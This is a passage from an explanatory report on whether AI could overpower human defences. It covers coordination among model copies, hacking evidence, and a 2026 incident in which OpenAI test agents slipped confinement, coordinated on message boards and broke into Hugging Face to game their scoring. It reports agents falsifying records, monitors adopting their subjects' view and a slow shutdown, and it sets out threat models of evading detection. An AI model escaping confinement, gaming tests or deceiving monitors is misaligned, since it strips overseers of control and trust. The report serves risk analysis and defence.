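This assumes that many copies of a model would behave as a single actor. They might, because copies with the same training tend to reason alike and can predict one another's decisions. Suppose 1,000 copies learn of a secret plan and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to people. The chance that none reports it is about 1 in 23,000 if they decide independently, but 99 per cent if they all make the same decision.

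But copies of a model can have different instructions, memories and information, and some may work for customers with opposing interests. Whether they cooperate depends as much on their goals as on their similarity. Copies that all aim for the same change in the world have good reason to cooperate, because it makes little difference which of them brings it about. But if each copy's goal is to complete its own task or keep itself running, they may compete for the same chips even though their training was identical.

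AI systems from different companies could also cooperate. Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems forming a coalition and overthrowing human control, much as political factions join in a coup. A close race between companies would then do little to protect people, because the systems that were supposed to check one another would be on the same side.

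## Whether human defences would be overwhelmed

An AI that had outpaced its rivals, or joined forces with them, would still have to overcome human defences. It would need access to important computers, materials or people. It would also have to keep operating while humans tried to stop it, and then destroy their ability to recover. If it failed to destroy that ability, survivors of even a terrible disaster could rebuild and regain control.

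Evidence about one of these stages doesn't establish the others, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue. They distinguish three permanent outcomes, which can overlap: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could suffer the last of these while remaining numerous and prosperous. For outcomes that come about through a catastrophe,

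chance of a permanent outcome = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding every permanent outcome afterwards)

If the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent and people could avoid a permanent outcome 95 per cent of the time, the chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome would be 1 per cent. Better preparation for recovery that raised the 95 to 99 per cent would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent, even if catastrophes remained as likely. A gradual handover of control to AI needs no catastrophe, so its probability must be added.

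### Computer networks

Most of the evidence is about access, and most of that comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, doing so in three of ten attempts. A model that succeeded at each step about 96 per cent of the time would complete the attack about as often. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Completing the simulation also doesn't show that an AI could succeed against a network whose owners notice the attack and respond.

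AISI's later results rose above its earlier trend, and in September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first time it had given a model that rating. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of Astra's abilities, and doesn't mean that Astra could defeat every network's defences or that customers can use all of its abilities.

Criminals began to use AI agents widely in autumn 2026. HuffPost Greece (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. The campaign cost about $5,000 in computing power, or about $50 per company breached. About one attempt in 12 worked, and some of the break-ins did little harm. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had affected only a secondary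 page of user instructions.

In November, Google reported what was probably the first criminal attack in which AI found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). The targets were French media, entertainment and education sites. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in the same month. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

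It is harder to tell how much these attacks have increased the total damage. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reports of attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It classifies only 25 of the 289 attacks since 2023 as run by AI on its own. These figures count published reports, so part of the rise may come from greater attention to such attacks.

A Reuters survey of 16 companies found that most recorded 30 to 100 per cent more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026). On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, because its teams had no time left. But Rapid7 saw no rise in critical incidents, although attacks rose by 41 per cent, and Sophos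 and Huntress saw no increase in cases.

The attackers ran short of time too. When one American company tried to pay a ransom, the hackers replied that they were busy and asked it to wait. An AI acting for itself would not be limited by how much time human attackers have.

Many attacks still succeed because defenders neglect maintenance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI-assisted attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and more cheaply, according to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*. Amazon described a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some long attempts failed, but the attackers once found and used a previously unknown flaw. Ordinary precautions can therefore stop many attacks, but not all.

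### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test so far of both attackers and defenders happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards and tried to cut the agents off from the internet. Some agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

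Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spanning less than five days, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

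| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
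| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

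The incident fell far short of an attempt to seize power. The agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, though they also copied private code and obtained passwords and other credentials. The incident is evidence that AI agents can divide up a large project and carry out much of it without human direction. It is weaker evidence of how well they could hide a long campaign, because they concealed their actions mostly to improve their scores.

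It took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies found the answer three days later, when they compared the credentials that agents had taken.

The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was or why it happened. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

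By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and some had reused material left behind by the earlier attackers. The company stopped the tests after it investigated the alert. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI owned the models and could inspect its own records, yet a complete shutdown took about ten days. Shutting down an AI would be harder if it had copies on computers that people didn't know about.

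### What people did with the warnings

Sceptics of a fast takeoff expect failures to give people warning, as they did several times in this case. Staff saw the agents communicating and reaching the internet weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July security problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

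OpenAI responded much more strongly after the attack. It locked away the research model, delayed the training of its leading models, tightened its security and called the incident a "warning shot". A failure can therefore change what a company does, but the earlier, less damaging ones had not been enough to prompt a response this strong.

About eight weeks passed between the late May observations and the discovery on 20 July. If AI research were moving at ten times its present pace, it would make roughly 18 months' worth of progress in that time.

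### Biology

Biological attacks worry many researchers because a disease can spread without further help from the attacker, while a defence has to reach much of the population. The evidence on whether AI makes such attacks easier is mixed. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference on the main measure (Hong et al., 2026).

A trial of that size could have missed a large effect. Suppose a tenth of the participants could succeed without AI. With two equal groups and the usual threshold for statistical significance, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference only if AI raised that share to about 28 per cent. The models tested are also old by now, and the result for novices is little evidence of how much AI could help trained biologists.

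In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Together with the trial, this suggests that laboratory skill and equipment were still important barriers. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and later models may be more capable.

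Defenders can use AI to recognise outbreaks and design treatments, but they face the physical delays described earlier. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours, whereas a vaccine has to be made, tested and delivered, and people have to agree to take it. Isolation and protective equipment work sooner, but only if supplies exist and people use them.

### Persuasion

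An AI that can't break into a system might persuade someone to give it access. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

These results make it hard to claim that human experts set a ceiling on persuasion. But one person can decide alone to make a donation, whereas many dangerous actions require several people's approval. Suppose an AI could persuade any given person 20 per cent of the time. If it needed approval from three officials who judged independently, it would persuade all three 0.8 per cent of the time. If it needed only one of 50 employees to give it access, it would almost certainly succeed, provided nobody reported the earlier attempts.

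Rules that require several approvals protect against persuasion only while people take them seriously. If the officials all ask the same AI for advice, their judgements are no longer independent. A person who approves a thousand routine requests may also stop reading them. Persuasion is therefore a greater danger to institutions that already depend on AI.

### Force and survival

Killing everyone would be much harder than causing a great disaster. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines three possible routes to extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. It judges that nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction and that either of the other routes would be immensely difficult, though they could not be ruled out. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, so an attacker would have to defeat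 the survivors as well as their societies.

The RAND researchers also argued that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, get human help or avoid detection, and eventually survive without people to maintain it. These requirements make extinction unlikely to result from a brief, unplanned attack, but they are less reassuring about an AI whose only goal is control.

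Nuclear weapons protect a state by letting it retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons, and better intelligence gives an attacker a 97 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker still has only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. Even an attacker with much better AI than its target might not dare to attack.

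This defence works best against governments, which have cities and citizens to lose. An AI acting for itself may care about neither, though it would still need data centres and electricity, which people could threaten to destroy. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. It took nine days to identify OpenAI's agents even though both companies wanted to help, so a government attacked by a well-hidden AI might blame the wrong country.

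The balance between attack and defence differs across these areas.

| Area | Evidence about AI's ability | Main obstacle for an attacker | Main weakness of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Successful simulated and real attacks | Discovery, shutdown and systems kept offline | Slow repairs and too few responders |
| Biology | No significant benefit to novices in one trial of older models | Laboratory work | Treatments take time to produce and deliver |
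| Persuasion | Better results than human experts in experiments | Decisions that need several independent people | A single insider may be enough to give access |
| Armed force | Scenarios, with no direct test | Equipment, maintenance and retaliation | Uncertainty about who attacked |

AI has shown the most ability in hacking, but hacking alone cannot do most of the physical work of a takeover. Hacking may be most useful to an AI for getting money, information and control over machines, which it could then use in the other areas.

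### When attackers need one success and when they need many

An attacker who wants to break into any system at all needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attempt. At the 30 per cent success rate from AISI's simulation, an AI that made ten independent attempts on one network would have a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

The hacker who breached over 100 companies could ignore the 1,100 websites that resisted. An AI trying to overwhelm a whole society could not do the same if it needed control of specific power stations, banks and military systems. If it had to break into ten particular networks, with one attempt at each, its chance of breaching all ten would be about 1 in 170,000.

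These figures assume that the networks fail independently, which they won't if they share the same software, because a single flaw can let the same attack work on all of them. In October 2026, researchers using AI found hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and European governments temporarily took some of their sites offline. Disconnecting a system can protect it before a repair is available, as long as people can manage without it.

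An attacker who has to stay hidden also needs to succeed many times, because the defender needs to notice only one mistake. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of finishing without one is only 19 per cent.

That advantage depends on how quickly defenders respond. The table shows the chance that the attack finishes before defenders can stop it, assuming every alarm leads to an effective response after a fixed delay.

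| Time needed to respond | One step per hour | One step per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 54% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 100% |

A security team that responds within half an hour does very well against an attacker working at human speed, but badly against one that takes a step every minute. Microsoft described an AI agent that went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes. This was a single case, but many security teams would not have read the alert by the time the agent finished.

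Eurasia Review argues that systems should refuse unauthorised requests automatically, wherever the data is kept, so that protection doesn't depend on somebody investigating in time. This reduces the AI's advantage of speed, but it doesn't help if the AI has permission because it deceived someone or its owners gave it too much authority.

An AI needs secrecy less as it becomes stronger. Once it controls enough machines, people can't stop it even if they detect it. Its need to stay hidden therefore protects people mainly early on, before it gains power that they can't take back.

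### Defenders with AI of their own

The most hopeful argument about a fast takeoff is that people won't face advanced AI with today's defences. If a slightly weaker version usually comes first, as Christiano expects, defenders will already have AI nearly as strong as the attacker's. They also have more computers, legal control over their systems and detailed knowledge of them, and they can search for weaknesses before an attack.

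Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can help defenders. An AI that sorted through security data helped to detect an attack on the company. The company then used other AI agents to analyse over 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days.

But Hugging Face had trouble getting the AI it needed. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from a criminal planning one, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. That worked in July 2026, when the best open models were only months behind the leading models. In a fast takeoff, a lag of the same length could leave defenders with far weaker AI unless companies had arranged access for them in advance.

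Even good defensive AI doesn't help where nobody has turned it on. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on a sample of records from the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The ordinary ChatGPT setup could also reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. The company had left such protections out of the tests to measure the models' full abilities, so its most dangerous models were running with fewer safeguards than the ones it sold.

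How closely the defender's AI must match the attacker's depends on whether they find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each AI finds 90 per cent of them. If they find them independently, the attacker will find an average of nine that the defender missed. If both sides use the same model and it always finds the same 90, the attacker will find none, provided the defender searches first and repairs everything it finds. Early access to the attacker's model may therefore help a defender more than a slightly better model that arrives late.

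Fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding it. A bank may have to test a fix before installing it, and a hospital may depend on equipment whose maker no longer provides updates. AI can write a fix quickly, but that does not remove these delays. If finding flaws becomes easy before fixing them does, attackers may gain the advantage for a while, even if both sides have identical AI.

People must also be able to trust their AI defenders. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to review, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an attempt to insert malicious code into a private Hugging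 Face project was deceptive.

The investigators found no case in which their AI had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed one. At least 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained entries that the agents had successfully falsified, all of them in small experiments. This seriously weakens the argument that AI will protect people from AI. In a faster takeoff, defenders would have to rely more on AI and would have less time to check it.

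Using a different model to watch for misconduct would reduce the risk that the watcher shares the attacker's aims. Simple controls that need no AI, such as a physical switch or a rule that blocks a connection, can also help. OpenAI concluded that defences should overlap and work independently, because no single one is certain to hold.

### How partial failures combine

Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe as a process that must get past several barriers. Developers can give an AI acceptable aims, detect problems through testing and confine it. Governments can regulate its use, people can intervene when something goes wrong, and societies can recover afterwards. A barrier that holds blocks any route to catastrophe that has to pass it, though other routes may remain open.

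OpenAI's training, confinement and monitoring all failed before the attack on Hugging Face. The harm remained limited because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked out the remaining agents, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt its damaged systems.

If six barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all six fail together only once in a million cases. But suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of something that disables all of them at once. The total risk is then about 2 per cent, or 20,000 times as high. Strengthening each barrier would reduce that risk very little unless it also removed the common cause.

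Defences can fail together when they share staff, computer systems, electricity or the same defensive AI. A fast takeoff could also make them fail together by leaving testers, governments and security teams short of time at once, even if each defence would have worked well at a slower pace.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. They note that a growing gap doesn't by itself mean control has failed, since existing safeguards may have plenty of margin. There is no common scale for measuring both sides, so the idea can't be used to predict when control would fail or how likely that is. It does suggest that defenders need to watch whether their ability to test, restrict and interrupt AI keeps up with the actions they allow it to take.

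Humanity's ability to recover may be the hardest defence for an AI to overcome by violence. Communities depend on different things, so a disaster that ruins one country may leave another able to help. This diversity offers little protection against a gradual handover of control, especially if every country comes to depend on the same few AI systems.

Nintil argues that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making society resilient might be easier than giving AI the right aims. Offline backups, manual controls for power grids and stocks of protective equipment would also help against human attackers and natural disasters. Many of these take years to put in place, so in a takeoff lasting months people would have to rely largely on the defences they already had.
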